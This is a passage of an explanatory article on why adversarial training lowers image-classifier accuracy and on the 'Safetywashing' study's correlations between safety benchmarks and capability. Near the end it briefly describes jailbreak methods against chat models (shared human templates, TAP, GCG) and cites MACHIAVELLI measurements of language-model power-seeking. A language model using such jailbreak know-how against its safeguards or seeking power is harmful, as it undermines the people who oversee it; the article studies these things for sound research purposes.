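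The 19% comes from the examples where the strong feature is misleading, which make up 5% of ordinary data. A classifier that makes errors on only 1% of all examples must get at least four in five of these right, which it can do only by following the weak features over the strong one. After an attack, the other 95% of examples look the same as the misleading ones, because the strong feature points one way and the weak features point the other. The classifier follows the weak features again, but now they are wrong, so it can be right on at most one in five of the 95%, which is 19% of all examples. More data does not help, because the conflict lies in the problem itself.

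Adversarial training makes the classifier rely on the strong feature alone. In a linear classifier with weights *w*ᵢ, an attack with budget ε lowers the correct class's score by ε Σ|*w*ᵢ|. A weak feature with a positive weight adds η*w*ᵢ to that score on average, but the attack subtracts ε*w*ᵢ. If ε exceeds η, the feature lowers the score on net, so training sets its weight to zero. The resulting classifier has 95% accuracy with or without an attack, which is more than four points below the clean accuracy of a classifier trained without attacks.

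Tsipras and colleagues looked for the same pattern in a linear classifier that tells handwritten fives from sevens. Standard training gave weight even to pixels very weakly correlated with the label, while adversarial training gave no weight to pixels whose correlation was below a threshold that depended on the budget. They also tested whether accuracy falls only because adversarial training never uses unaltered images. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, clean accuracy was 92.2% with standard training and 79.6% with adversarial training. Training on batches that were half clean and half attacked raised clean accuracy to 84.7% but lowered robust accuracy from 41.9% to 37.6%, so the trade-off remained.

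### Do real photographs contain such features?

The theorem applies to ImageNet only if photographs contain patterns that predict the class well but change under tiny perturbations. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, set out to show that they do. They define a feature as any function *f* that turns an image into a number, scaled to have an average of zero and a variance of one. For two classes, labelled +1 and −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

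average of *y* × *f*(*x*) ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0.

It is robustly useful if some correlation remains after the worst perturbation within the budget:

average of min over δ of *y* × *f*(*x* + δ) ≥ γ, for some γ > 0.

A non-robust feature is a useful feature that fails the second test. Standard training does not distinguish between robust and non-robust features, because both lower the loss.

The key experiment in "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" trains a network on images whose labels look wrong to people. The researchers took a training image, say of a dog, and chose another class, say cat. They perturbed the image slightly until a standard network classified it as a cat, then stored it with the label "cat", though a person would still see a dog. After doing this to the whole training set, they trained a new network on the altered images and tested it on ordinary images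 with correct labels. They used CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of the ImageNet classes into a few broad ones such as dog, bird and fish.

| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| New class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| New class chosen by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

In the random version, an image's visible content gives almost no information about its new label, so the network must have learned mainly from the perturbations. What it learned also worked on unattacked photographs. The perturbations therefore contained patterns that also occur in real images of the target class.

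The fixed rule is a harder test than the random version. If it labels every dog image as a cat, a network that learns from visible content will classify real dogs as cats and score badly. The 64.4% accuracy on Restricted ImageNet shows that the hidden patterns outweighed the misleading visible content. The fixed rule also addresses an objection to the random version, where Gabriel Goh found that the perturbations leak a small amount of robust information. Under the fixed rule, the robust content of the original image points to the wrong class.

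Ilyas and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment. For each training image, they started with an unrelated photograph and altered it until an adversarially trained network represented it in nearly the same way as the training image. This kept the features that the robust network uses and made the others uninformative. Standard training on the new images, without attacks, produced a network with good clean accuracy and considerable robustness.

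Shared non-robust features would also explain why attacks transfer between networks, a phenomenon Szegedy and colleagues observed in 2013. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the relabelled images. Attacks made on a ResNet-50 most often fooled the architectures that had learned most from the perturbations.

Non-robust features are not the only source of fragility. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that do not exploit these features, and what a network learns from such examples does not generalize. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) concludes that both these "adversarial bugs" and non-robust features contribute to fragility. It also examined why networks trained on the robust version of a dataset resist attack less well than adversarially trained ones. At some attack budgets where this gap existed, most successful attacks on a ResNet-50 trained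 on robust CIFAR-10 images used non-robust features rather than bugs. The paper's explanation is that robust features are partly made up of useful non-robust ones, so filtering cannot completely remove those non-robust features from a dataset.

The relabelling experiment is strong evidence that predictive non-robust features exist, but it doesn't show that giving them up must lower accuracy. Accuracy would have to fall only if those features carry information that the robust features lack. A dog's ears and the faint texture of its fur might both identify the breed, in which case a classifier could ignore the texture without losing accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues themselves describe a problem in which a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists, but standard training finds an accurate, fragile one.

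### Natural error and boundary error

A robust classifier has to be right about an image and also keep its answer when the image changes slightly. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, separate these two requirements:

robust error = natural error + boundary error.

Natural error is the share of unaltered images that the model gets wrong. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that a perturbation within the budget can push across a decision boundary.

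The standard ResNet-50 has a natural error of 24.2% on ImageNet. Its accuracy under attack is close to zero, so almost all the remaining 75.8% is boundary error. The version trained at 4/255 has a natural error of 36.0% and, judging by AutoAttack, a boundary error of about 29%. Adversarial training therefore cut the boundary error by about 47 points and raised the natural error by about 12.

TRADES, the training method of Zhang and colleagues, gives each type of error its own term:

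loss = *L*(*f*(*x*), *y*) + β × max over δ of *L*(*f*(*x*), *f*(*x* + δ)).

The first term compares the model's answer for the clean image with the label. The second compares the model's answers for the clean and attacked images, which pushes decision boundaries away from the training images. The second term doesn't use labels, so developers can also apply it to unlabelled photographs. The weight β (written 1/λ in the paper) sets how much clean accuracy to trade for robustness. PGD finds the attacked image, but it has to start from a slightly altered copy of the clean image, because the second term is at its minimum at the clean image and the gradient there is zero.

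Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with different values of β and tested it with 20-step PGD at about 8/255.

| β | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 0.4 | 87.9% | 41.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 3 | 83.8% | 49.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

As β grows, each additional point of accuracy under attack comes with a larger loss of clean accuracy. Raising β from 0.1 to 1 lowers clean accuracy by 4.3 points and raises accuracy under attack by 18.2 points. Raising it from 1 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by another 5.3 points but raises accuracy under attack by only 6.0. On MNIST, where the digits are easy to tell apart, raising β from 0.1 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by only about a quarter of a point.

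A different training method can sometimes improve both clean accuracy and robustness. With β = 1, TRADES gave a wide CIFAR-10 network 88.6% clean accuracy and 49.1% accuracy under PGD, compared with 87.3% and 47.0% for the network of Mądry and colleagues. The older network could therefore have been both more accurate and more robust, and some of its lost accuracy came from its training method.

TRADES may suit ImageNet less well. *THAT* (2021), a paper on large-scale adversarial training, points out that the second term of the TRADES loss compares the probabilities of all the classes. With many classes, those with near-zero probability make up most of the term, although they hardly matter for the prediction.

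The equation holds for any classifier, including one with no error of either kind, so it can't be used to explain the trade-off. Zhang and colleagues use an example to show that the two errors can conflict. Inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the label switches at every interval of ε. A classifier that labels every input correctly has no natural error, but an attacker can always move an input into the next interval, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same answer is wrong half the time, with or without an attack. The conflict arises because inputs with different labels lie within ε of each other.

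### Are the classes too close together?

If photographs were like the stripes, some images from different classes would be almost identical. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) measured the L∞ distance from each training image to the nearest training image with a different label. A budget of ε is safe if the classes are at least 2ε apart, because two images from different classes then can't be perturbed into the same image. The table converts the paper's results to the 0–255 scale and adds the largest safe budget, which is half the smallest distance. SVHN is a dataset of photographed house numbers.

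| Dataset | Usual budget in their comparison | Smallest distance between classes | Largest safe budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 25.5 | 188 | 94 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 54 | 27 |
| SVHN | 8 | 24 | 12 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 1.3 | 46 | 23 |

These figures exclude a handful of very noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels. The perturbation budget for Restricted ImageNet is small, at 1.3/255, but the classes are far enough apart even for a budget of 8/255.

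Yang and colleagues then prove that separated classes allow a classifier that is both accurate and robust. For each class *i*, it computes

*f*ᵢ(*x*) = (distance from *x* to the nearest possible image of class *i*) / *r*,

and chooses the class with the smallest value. If the classes are at least 2*r* apart, an unaltered image has a value of 0 for its own class and at least 2 for every other. A perturbation of size *r* can change each value by at most 1. The correct class therefore stays at 1 or below and the others stay at 1 or above, so any perturbation smaller than *r* leaves the answer correct.

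This rules out the stripes as a model of these datasets, but it is a weaker reply to Tsipras and colleagues than it seems. Their proof concerns all possible images of each class, while the measurements concern a finite sample, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. In high dimensions the difference can be enormous. In the problem with 150,528 weak features, for example, noise alone typically makes two examples from opposite classes differ by about 6 in the feature where they differ most, whereas the attack moves each feature by only 0.015. These classes would appear widely separated in the nearest-neighbour test, even though no classifier for them can be both highly accurate and robust.

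Human vision is perhaps better evidence that a robust and accurate classifier exists, because people recognise objects well and do not notice small perturbations. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people score below the best models on some benchmarks, possibly because the models use brittle features that people ignore. If so, human vision shows only that robust classification is possible at human accuracy, not that it is possible at the accuracy of the best standard models.

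Even a proof that the ideal classifier exists would not provide a way to train it. Yang and colleagues' classifier requires the distance to every possible image of each class, but a developer has only the training set.

### Too little data

Robust classification may take more examples to learn than ordinary classification. Ludwig Schmidt and others argued this in a 2018 paper for a simple statistical problem. As Tsipras and colleagues summarise it, robustness requires more examples than ordinary accuracy by a factor that grows polynomially with the number of dimensions. The trade-off in that problem comes from limited data, since a classifier trained on unlimited data can be both robust and accurate.

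Prach and Lampert (2024) prove in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* that a robust classifier can need far more training data than a standard one. Their inputs have *d* − 1 large features, each +1 or −1, and a randomly drawn rule assigns a label to every combination of them. One last feature has the same sign as the label but a tiny magnitude. A standard classifier can predict every label correctly from the sign of this last feature. An attacker can set that feature to zero, so a robust classifier must know the rule instead. Because the rule is random, the classifier can't infer the label of one combination from the labels of others, so it can only guess on any combination missing from the training data.

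Even with just 28 features, a dataset the size of ImageNet would be far too small for such a problem. The 27 large features have about 134 million combinations, and 1,281,167 training examples cover less than 1% of them. Prach and Lampert show that any learning method then has a robust accuracy below 51%, averaged over all possible rules, compared with 50% for guessing. Yet a classifier with 100% robust accuracy exists for every rule. A method that ignores the fragile feature also loses the clean accuracy that feature provides, because it has to guess on ordinary examples too.

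Real photographs are much more regular than a random rule, so the theorem shows only what can happen. Prach and Lampert looked for milder signs of the same problem in MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. More training data reliably increased robust accuracy on all three. They also found directions in image space along which the images hardly vary, but which a standard network can still use to classify them accurately. A robust classifier cannot use these directions, because a small perturbation can overwhelm the differences along them. The experiments used L2 budgets of 36/255 and mostly networks with built-in robustness guarantees, so they are only indirectly relevant to PGD training at 8/255.

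Yang and colleagues also attribute the problem to poor generalisation. The most robust training methods they tested produced models that were much more accurate on training images than on test images. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training so that it memorises less, narrowed this gap for TRADES and for robust self-training, a method that uses unlabelled images. It also raised both clean and robust test accuracy, which suggests that the two were not in direct conflict in these models, since a general aid to learning improved both.

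A result from Tsipras and colleagues appears to contradict the data explanation. They trained networks on increasingly large subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet. With few images, adversarial training sometimes raised clean accuracy, especially on MNIST, because it acted as data augmentation. The benefit disappeared as the number of images grew, and on the full datasets adversarial training lowered accuracy.

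*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) describes theoretical work in which, for small perturbations, the gap in clean error between standard and robust training first grows with the amount of data, then shrinks, and vanishes with unlimited data. This may be because standard training learns easy, fragile features early, while robust training needs many more images to find replacements. We can't distinguish this pattern from a permanent gap using experiments that stop at the size of today's datasets.

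*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff* also proves that robust self-training removes the trade-off in linear regression without noise. Robust self-training uses a standard model to label extra images, then trains robustly on these and the original images. The proof does not cover deep networks or noisy labels, and ImageNet classification involves both.

### Networks that are too small

A robust classifier may also need to be more complex than an accurate one. Preetum Nakkiran proposed this in 2019, and Mądry and colleagues had already found that adversarial training failed on small MNIST networks even though standard training worked on them. If a network can learn only a limited number of patterns, learning to resist perturbations could displace some of the distinctions it needs to classify ordinary photographs.

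Deng, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Architecture Selection via the Trade-off Between Accuracy and Robustness*, offer a way to measure the cost for a given architecture. They train it to minimise

ξ × (loss under attack) + (1 − ξ) × (loss on clean images)

for values of ξ between 0 and 1, and plot the two losses against each other. The difference in clean loss between the two ends of the curve is the price of making that architecture as robust as it can be. The curves varied with the number of layers, the number of neurons and the type of network, so the price is at least partly a property of the model and not only of the images.

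Their theory for linear models also helps explain why adversarial training can improve accuracy when data are scarce. When there are more weights than examples, training against L∞ attacks is equivalent to LASSO, a standard statistical method that penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values and so sets many weights to zero. This penalty prevents overfitting to a few examples, but it lowers accuracy once there are enough data to estimate the small weights properly.

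Performance on attacked training images can distinguish a shortage of capacity from a shortage of data, because a network that is too small will fail on those images as well as on attacked test images. Prach and Lampert found that their robust architectures could fit the training data robustly and failed only on new images, so capacity did not limit these networks on small images.

ImageNet could be different, since it has more classes and much larger images. Larger networks lose less accuracy to adversarial training there, which is consistent with a shortage of capacity. But larger networks often generalise better too, so a shortage of data could still be the cause.

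### Is the objective wrong?

In all these explanations, a robust model should give the same answer for every image in the ε-ball. Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022) argue in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* that this requirement causes the trade-off. For example, if 90% of people would call a blurred photograph a wolf rather than a husky, but only 70% would for a slightly altered version, a perfect model would report 90% for the first image and 70% for the second. Adversarial training treats the second answer as an error because its target is 90% for both images.

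In their notation, *p*(*y*|*x*) is the true probability of each label for image *x*, and *p*_θ(*y*|*x*) is the model's estimate. KL divergence measures how far the estimate is from the truth. The usual robust error is

average of max over *x*′ of KL( *p*(*y*|*x*) ‖ *p*_θ(*y*|*x*′) ),

where *x*′ ranges over the ε-ball around *x*. Even the true probabilities do not minimise this error in general, so a model that trains on it learns answers that are too uniform. Pang and colleagues replace it with the self-consistent robust error, or SCORE:

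average of max over *x*′ of KL( *p*(*y*|*x*′) ‖ *p*_θ(*y*|*x*′) ).

The only change is a prime on the first *x*. The model now has to match the correct answer for the altered image, so a model that outputs the true probabilities has an error of zero.

The trouble is that nobody knows the true probabilities for altered photographs. Pang and colleagues therefore work with bounds. If a true distance *D* takes the place of KL divergence, then

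|*R* − *C*| ≤ SCORE ≤ *R* + *C*,

where *R* is the usual robust error and *C* measures how much the true label probabilities change within the ball. Lowering *R* helps at first, but once *R* falls below *C*, lowering it further forces SCORE up. In a one-dimensional example, where they could compute *C* as about 0.12, this is what happened during training.

"Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition" argues that the loss of accuracy may come from how robust error is usually defined, and proposes a new definition. The paper replaced KL divergence with squared error in existing training methods and, with the help of a million generated images, reached top ranks on RobustBench for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. This is only weak evidence for its explanation, because the practical version still compares the model's answer for the attacked image with the label of the original.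 Its success may come more from squared error than from the new definition.

The dispute is over the size of *C*. If true labels hardly change within the budget, requiring a constant answer does not lower accuracy. A large enough budget can change what an image shows. When Tsipras and colleagues attacked robust networks on Restricted ImageNet with much larger budgets than in training, up to 64/255 under the L∞ norm, the resulting images often looked to people like another class. They note that training against such attacks would be impossible, but 64/255 is eight times the 8/255 budget.

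In a 2024 scaling study of CIFAR-10, Brian Bartoldson and others found that some successful attacks at the usual perturbation budget produced images that no longer matched their original labels. This is consistent with the distances that Yang and colleagues measured, because an image can become unrecognisable without coming close to any photograph of another class. CIFAR-10 images also have so few pixels that some are hard to recognise even before an attack. ImageNet photographs contain far more detail, so attacks may invalidate their labels less often. However, many ImageNet validation images show objects from several classes, which makes their single correct label doubtful even without an attack.

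Part of the disagreement is about what robustness means. Liu (2026), in *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms*, distinguishes three definitions. Each requires the model's prediction on the altered input to match a different label: the true label of the original input, the model's own prediction on the original input, or the true label of the altered input. PGD scores use the original true label, the second term of TRADES uses the model's original prediction, and SCORE uses the true label of the altered input. The three definitions agree only if the model classifies the original input correctly and the perturbation doesn't change the true class.

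Liu also derives a relation between these quantities for classifiers that choose every class equally often:

*Ã* = *A*(2*A*\* − 1) + (1 − *A*\*),

where *A* is clean accuracy, *A*\* is the share of answers that a perturbation leaves unchanged, and *Ã* is accuracy on perturbed inputs. If *A*\* is below one half, higher clean accuracy lowers *Ã*, which looks like a general law behind the trade-off. But the formula simply adds the right answers that stay the same to the wrong answers that change, so it treats every changed wrong answer as becoming right. With two classes that is true. With 1,000 classes and an attacker who wants errors, it is not. For a standard ResNet-50 with 75.8% clean accuracy whose every answer changes, the formula gives 24% accuracy under attack, while the measured figure is close to zero. The relation therefore cannot explain the results on ImageNet.

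### Which explanations fit ImageNet?

The most informative ImageNet result is that adversarial training with a budget of only 0.5/255 lowers a ResNet-50's accuracy by about two points. A change of 0.5/255 is half a brightness step, too small to store in an ordinary image file, and it cannot plausibly turn one class into another. Neither overlapping classes nor changing labels can therefore account for this loss. They might contribute to the loss at 8/255, but testing that would require people to label a good sample of attacked ImageNet photographs.

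Non-robust features fit the pattern better. If they all had the same strength, as in the problem of Tsipras and colleagues, accuracy would drop suddenly once the budget passed a threshold. If their strengths vary, each increase in the budget makes a few more of them useless, and accuracy falls gradually, as it does on ImageNet. For very small budgets, the theory of Deng and colleagues predicts that the increase in clean loss grows as ε², so doubling the budget should quadruple the increase. The accuracy lost by ResNet-50 grows by a factor of only about 1.8 with each doubling. Accuracy and loss are different measures, but budgets of 0.5/255 and above are probably too large for the ε² approximation.

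AdvProp raised clean accuracy by giving attacked training images their own normalisation layers, which is further evidence that training on attacked images does not in itself lower accuracy. Accuracy seems to fall when a network must process clean and attacked images in the same way, and so cannot rely on any feature an attacker can alter.

The relabelling experiment and the class distances both come from Restricted ImageNet, whose few broad classes are much easier to separate than the 1,000 narrow classes of full ImageNet. A robust network can probably tell a dog from a fish by shape, but telling two similar terriers apart may depend on fine texture, which a small perturbation can disguise. Non-robust features could therefore matter more on the full dataset, though these experiments do not show this.

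The data explanation also lacks a direct test at this scale, because AdvXL had no matching standard model. The decisive experiment would be to train matched pairs of standard and robust networks on increasingly large datasets. The gap in clean accuracy should eventually close if it comes from a shortage of data, but level off above zero if the trade-off is inherent. Repeating the experiment with larger networks would also test the capacity explanation.

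These explanations can all be true. Most plausibly, robust networks lose fragile but predictive features, and with present datasets and model sizes they learn only some of the robust features that could replace them. It is still unknown whether robust replacements exist for all the lost information, including the differences between similar dog breeds.

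## How was the correlation with capability measured?

Most research on the drawbacks of adversarial training compares a robust network with a standard version of the same network. The −41.8% correlation comes from a looser comparison, in which Ren and colleagues ranked a collection of trained networks by accuracy and by robustness. This was a small part of a study that applied the same test to dozens of AI safety benchmarks, mostly for language models.

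Ren and colleagues named their study "Safetywashing", by which they mean presenting a gain in general capability as progress on safety. They blame this on company public relations, the pursuit of grants, and a habit of treating whatever a safety team publishes as safety research. Some people use the word, which echoes "greenwashing", more broadly for safety work that a company does mainly for publicity.

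Ren and colleagues distrust verbal arguments about which benchmarks merely track capability, and they list plausible arguments on both sides for adversarial robustness. Robustness may have little to do with capability, just as resistance to poison does not make a person more intelligent. But a robust model may also have better internal representations, and driverless cars would be more capable if they failed less often, so robustness and capability may be the same thing. Ren and colleagues proposed to settle such questions by measuring correlations.

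### The capability score

For language models, Ren and colleagues first combined each model's test results into one number. They ran 26 chat models and 27 base models (which have learned to predict text but not to follow instructions) on 12 common benchmarks, including MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They put the results in a matrix *B* with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and rescaled every column to mean 0 and variance 1.

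Principal component analysis then finds the direction along which the models differ most. It looks for a list of weights *v*, one per benchmark and with a total length of 1, that gives the weighted sums the largest possible variance. The capability score of model *i* is its weighted sum:

score_i = Σ_j *B*_ij × *v*_j.

Benchmarks that correlate with the others get more weight. Among the chat models, scores ranged from −7.56 for the smallest Qwen1.5 model (half a billion parameters) to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B. The scores are relative, so adding or removing models would change them.

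One number can summarise 12 benchmarks only if models that do well on one tend to do well on the others. The first component captured 70.8% of the variance among chat models and 78.3% among base models. For the chat models, the average correlation between pairs of capability benchmarks was 67.5%. If every pair had exactly that correlation, the first component would weight all the benchmarks equally and capture (1 + 11 × 0.675)/12, or about 70%, of the variance. The actual figure is almost the same, so the capability score is probably close to a plain average.

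adamk, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, summarised the study on the discussion forum LessWrong. In the comments, adamk, one of the study's authors, also expected plain averages to give very similar results. The score agrees well with the amount of computation used in training, too. For base models, the rank correlation between the two was 96.5%.

For vision models, Ren and colleagues used clean accuracy on ImageNet as the entire capability score. They reported correlations with training compute for most of the language benchmarks but none of the vision ones.

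### Spearman correlation with five models

In the second step, Ren and colleagues compared the capability score with the safety score. They made sure that a higher safety score always meant a safer model, for example by counting failed attacks instead of successful ones. They then computed the Spearman correlation, the standard rank correlation.

The table shows the calculation for five invented models. Rank 1 is the highest score, and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks.

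| Model | Clean accuracy | Rank | Accuracy under PGD | Rank | *d* | *d*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 76% | 1 | 2% | 4 | −3 | 9 |
| B | 72% | 2 | 6% | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| C | 68% | 3 | 12% | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 60% | 4 | 1% | 5 | −1 | 1 |
| E | 54% | 5 | 20% | 1 | 4 | 16 |

When no two models tie, the correlation for *n* models is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)).

The squared differences add up to 28, so ρ = 1 − 168/120 = −0.4, or −40%. This is close to the figure for PGD on ImageNet.

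Models A, B, C and E rank in exactly opposite orders on the two measures, so without model D the correlation would be −100%. D is poor at both tasks, and including it raises the correlation to −40%. In a set of 63 models, no single model can change the correlation that much, but a group of similar models can.

Using ranks prevents one extreme score from dominating the result. If model E scored 50% under PGD instead of 20%, the correlation would stay the same. But with ranks, a gap of a tenth of a point counts as much as a gap of ten points if no other model's score lies in between.

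### The two results for vision

If both sets of scores were roughly normally distributed, the correlation of −41.8% for PGD would mean that the more accurate of two randomly chosen models was easier to fool about 64% of the time.

Ren and colleagues give no margin of error. For 63 independent models drawn at random, the usual approximation gives a 95% interval from about −61% to −18%, which would make a true correlation of zero unlikely. But many of the models are versions of the same few networks, so this interval is too narrow.

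The other vision benchmark, ImageNet-A, gave almost the opposite result. It consists of unaltered natural photographs. Its creators, two of whom also co-wrote the safetywashing study, selected them because an existing classifier got them wrong. Accuracy on ImageNet-A had a correlation of 97.9% with ordinary ImageNet accuracy, so a model's place in one ranking nearly determines its place in the other. For comparison, Ren and colleagues cite a correlation of 81.5% between the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams that test much the same skills.

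ImageNet-A and the PGD benchmark both contain images that classifiers get wrong, and researchers call both kinds adversarial. ImageNet-A is a fixed collection of photographs that were hard for the classifier used to select them, and a better classifier gets more of them right. PGD instead searches for new errors in whichever model it attacks, so a better classifier is tested on a new set of altered images.

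This explanation is plausible, but the two correlations do not isolate it, because they differ in the models used as well as the test. The ImageNet-A correlation (97.9%) is for 63 standard models, and the PGD correlation (−41.8%) is for adversarially trained ones. Only a plain ResNet-50 appears in both lists.

A second version of the study, published at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, partly fills this gap. Ren and colleagues combined ImageNet-A with ImageNet-O, a set of images unlike those in the training data, into a single score. This score correlated strongly with clean accuracy both among standard models and among robust ones, so the ImageNet-A result does not seem to depend on using standard models. They also reclassified ImageNet-A from a safety benchmark to a measure of capability, which makes sense because its correlation with ImageNet accuracy is 97.9%.

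The choice of metric can greatly affect the correlation, as the study's calibration results show. A calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it reports 70% confidence. For vision models, the Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a 98.5% correlation with accuracy, while the root mean square calibration error had a correlation of only 15.2%. The Brier score is the sum of a calibration term and a term that shrinks as accuracy rises, and the second term dominates across different models. Robust accuracy also depends partly on clean accuracy, yet the two are negatively correlated.

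### What the study leaves out

Ren and colleagues give the attack's budget, 8/255, and cite Mądry and colleagues for the method. They do not give the number of steps, the step size, the number of restarts, the loss or the number of test images in the main text or the appendix, so readers cannot tell from the paper alone how strong the attack was. They also report no second attack, such as AutoAttack, that could reveal a failure of PGD.

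These details matter most for models with scores near zero, because a few more attack steps could easily reverse their order. On 50,000 images, the difference between robust accuracies of 0.02% and 0.04% is only 10 images.

The definition of the PGD score is also a little uncertain. It could be the share of all images that the model classifies correctly under attack, or the share only among images it classified correctly before the attack. Model E in the example would score 20% on the first definition and 37% on the second. Clean accuracy is the maximum possible score only under the first definition. The NeurIPS version refers to "robust accuracy", which suggests the first.

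The number of models is also inconsistent. The text mentions 63 adversarially trained models, but the appendix lists 64, most likely because the first entry, a plain ResNet-50, is a standard model included for comparison. Including it in the calculation would hardly change the result. The mismatch is larger for calibration, with 44 standard models in the text and 27 in the list.

The two versions of the study report correlations with opposite signs for MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games that measures how often a language model seeks power or causes harm. For power-seeking among chat models, the first version gives a correlation of −46.1% and the NeurIPS version gives +46%. The correlations for the other two MACHIAVELLI measures also change sign but stay about the same size. The versions use slightly different sets of models and capability benchmarks, but such a close reversal suggests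 that one of them counted the wrong direction as safe. Based on the positive correlation, the NeurIPS version concludes that power-seeking declines as models improve.

A similar mistake is less likely for PGD. In the ResNet-50 family, training with larger perturbation budgets lowers clean accuracy and normally improves robustness, so a negative correlation is plausible. An independent team would still need each model's scores to check it.

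### The same pattern in language models

Ren and colleagues tested six kinds of adversarial text on chat models. The first three in the table are fixed sets of difficult questions, and the other three are jailbreaks, prompts meant to make a model comply with a harmful request. In every row, a positive figure means more capable models resist more often.

| Test | How people made it | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training compute |
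|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI | People wrote questions to fool earlier models | 81.5% | 86.1% |
| AdvGLUE | Typos, word swaps and similar changes, chosen to fool earlier models | 65.5% | 69.2% |
| AdvGLUE++ | Stronger word changes, chosen to fool newer chat models | 45.8% | 48.5% |
| Human jailbreaks | 1,405 templates that people wrote and shared | −31.4% | −15.2% |
| TAP | A second language model writes and refines the prompts | −42.8% | −22.5% |
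| GCG | A search using gradients adds a string of characters to the request | −28.4% | −9.2% |

AdvGLUE's questions are altered versions of questions from an ordinary language benchmark, GLUE, so the originals serve as a control. The original questions had a correlation of 61.7% with capability, slightly less than the altered ones, so for newer models AdvGLUE was evidently still an ordinary language test.

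Ren and colleagues see a direct parallel between the two fields. ANLI and ImageNet-A both consist of cases that fooled older models, and scores on both now follow general ability closely. GCG and PGD both use gradients to search for an input that makes the model fail, and robustness to either attack correlates negatively with capability. The researchers conclude that fixed adversarial datasets are more open to safetywashing than search-based attacks.

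The parallel between GCG and PGD is limited. An evaluator running PGD optimises the attack against each model under test, but the three jailbreak sets contain transfer attacks, which were not optimised this way. For a new chat model, the GCG prompts are also a fixed dataset, so their negative correlation with capability cannot be due to an attack that adapts to each model.

A jailbreak score also depends on whether a model can do what the attacker asks. All three sets use HarmBench, a collection of 410 harmful behaviours. When Ren and colleagues made the same requests without a jailbreak, the correlation for chat models was already −18.2%. For base models, it was −65.5% with plain requests and between −61.5% and −79.2% with jailbreaks. Base models have not been trained to refuse requests, so a weak one probably scores as resistant largely because it cannot produce a competent answer. This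 problem does not affect PGD, because any classifier can give a wrong label.

In the NeurIPS version, the choice of capability benchmarks affected the size of the correlation but not its sign. For GCG, the correlation was −18.8% with mathematics benchmarks alone, −23.8% with common-sense benchmarks and −33.9% with knowledge benchmarks. For AdvGLUE, it ranged from 37.0% to 70.8%. There is no equivalent check for PGD, where ImageNet accuracy was the only measure of capability.

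### From correlation to safetywashing

Ren and colleagues argue that if a safety benchmark correlates strongly with capability, a developer can raise the score just by building a more capable model. Such a benchmark does little to reward work on safety itself, and the developer can use it for safetywashing. If the correlation is low, the benchmark probably measures something that greater capability will not provide, so researchers have to work on it separately.

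Among the adversarial robustness benchmarks, ImageNet-A and ANLI are close to being capability tests, but the PGD and jailbreak benchmarks are not. About half of all the safety benchmarks in the study correlated highly with capability.

Ren and colleagues treat correlations below 40% as low, and they describe the PGD result of −41.8% that way. By their own definition, though, a negative value means that safety gets worse as capability increases. They draw that conclusion for sycophancy, the tendency of chat models to repeat the user's opinion, where the correlation was −66.8%. For PGD, they claim only that robustness is distinct from capability. This claim is safer because a correlation across existing models does not show that making a given model more accurate would make it easier to fool.

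They also warn that a low correlation doesn't indicate whether a benchmark is good. A test that scored models at random would have a correlation near zero and would measure nothing. The NeurIPS version adds that a low correlation can come from a flawed dataset, such as one with too few examples to detect small improvements. PGD at 8/255 clearly measures more than chance, because robust networks do far better than standard ones, but no correlation can show whether it measures a kind of safety that matters in practice.

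A high correlation can also be good news. If a benchmark measures a real safety problem and scores on it rise with capability, the problem may largely disappear as models grow. Ren and colleagues therefore advise researchers to work on benchmarks with a low correlation, because general progress will not solve them, but also to look for training methods that raise the correlation, so that future gains in capability also improve safety. For image classifiers, a training method that made robustness to PGD rise with accuracy would count as a success, and PGD would then be a less urgent target for research.

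### Correlation or slope?

In the LessWrong discussion, a commenter named nostalgebraist questioned whether correlation was the right quantity. One diagram in the study describes a benchmark as open to safetywashing if it has both a high correlation and a high slope, but the methods section never defines "slope". If it means the slope of a fitted straight line, then

slope = *r* × (spread of benchmark scores) / (spread of capability scores),

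where *r* is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation and spread means standard deviation. Once the correlation is known, the slope therefore adds only information about spread. nostalgebraist suggested reporting the correlation and the spread separately, or else the slope alone. A developer can only boast about a benchmark that rises a lot when capability rises, and the slope measures exactly that.

A straight line through the five invented models' scores has a slope of about −0.5, so each extra point of clean accuracy goes with a loss of half a point under PGD. If all the PGD scores were ten times smaller, the ranks and the Spearman correlation would stay the same, but the slope would be −0.05. All five models would then have almost no robustness to the attack, and the correlation would describe differences too small to matter.

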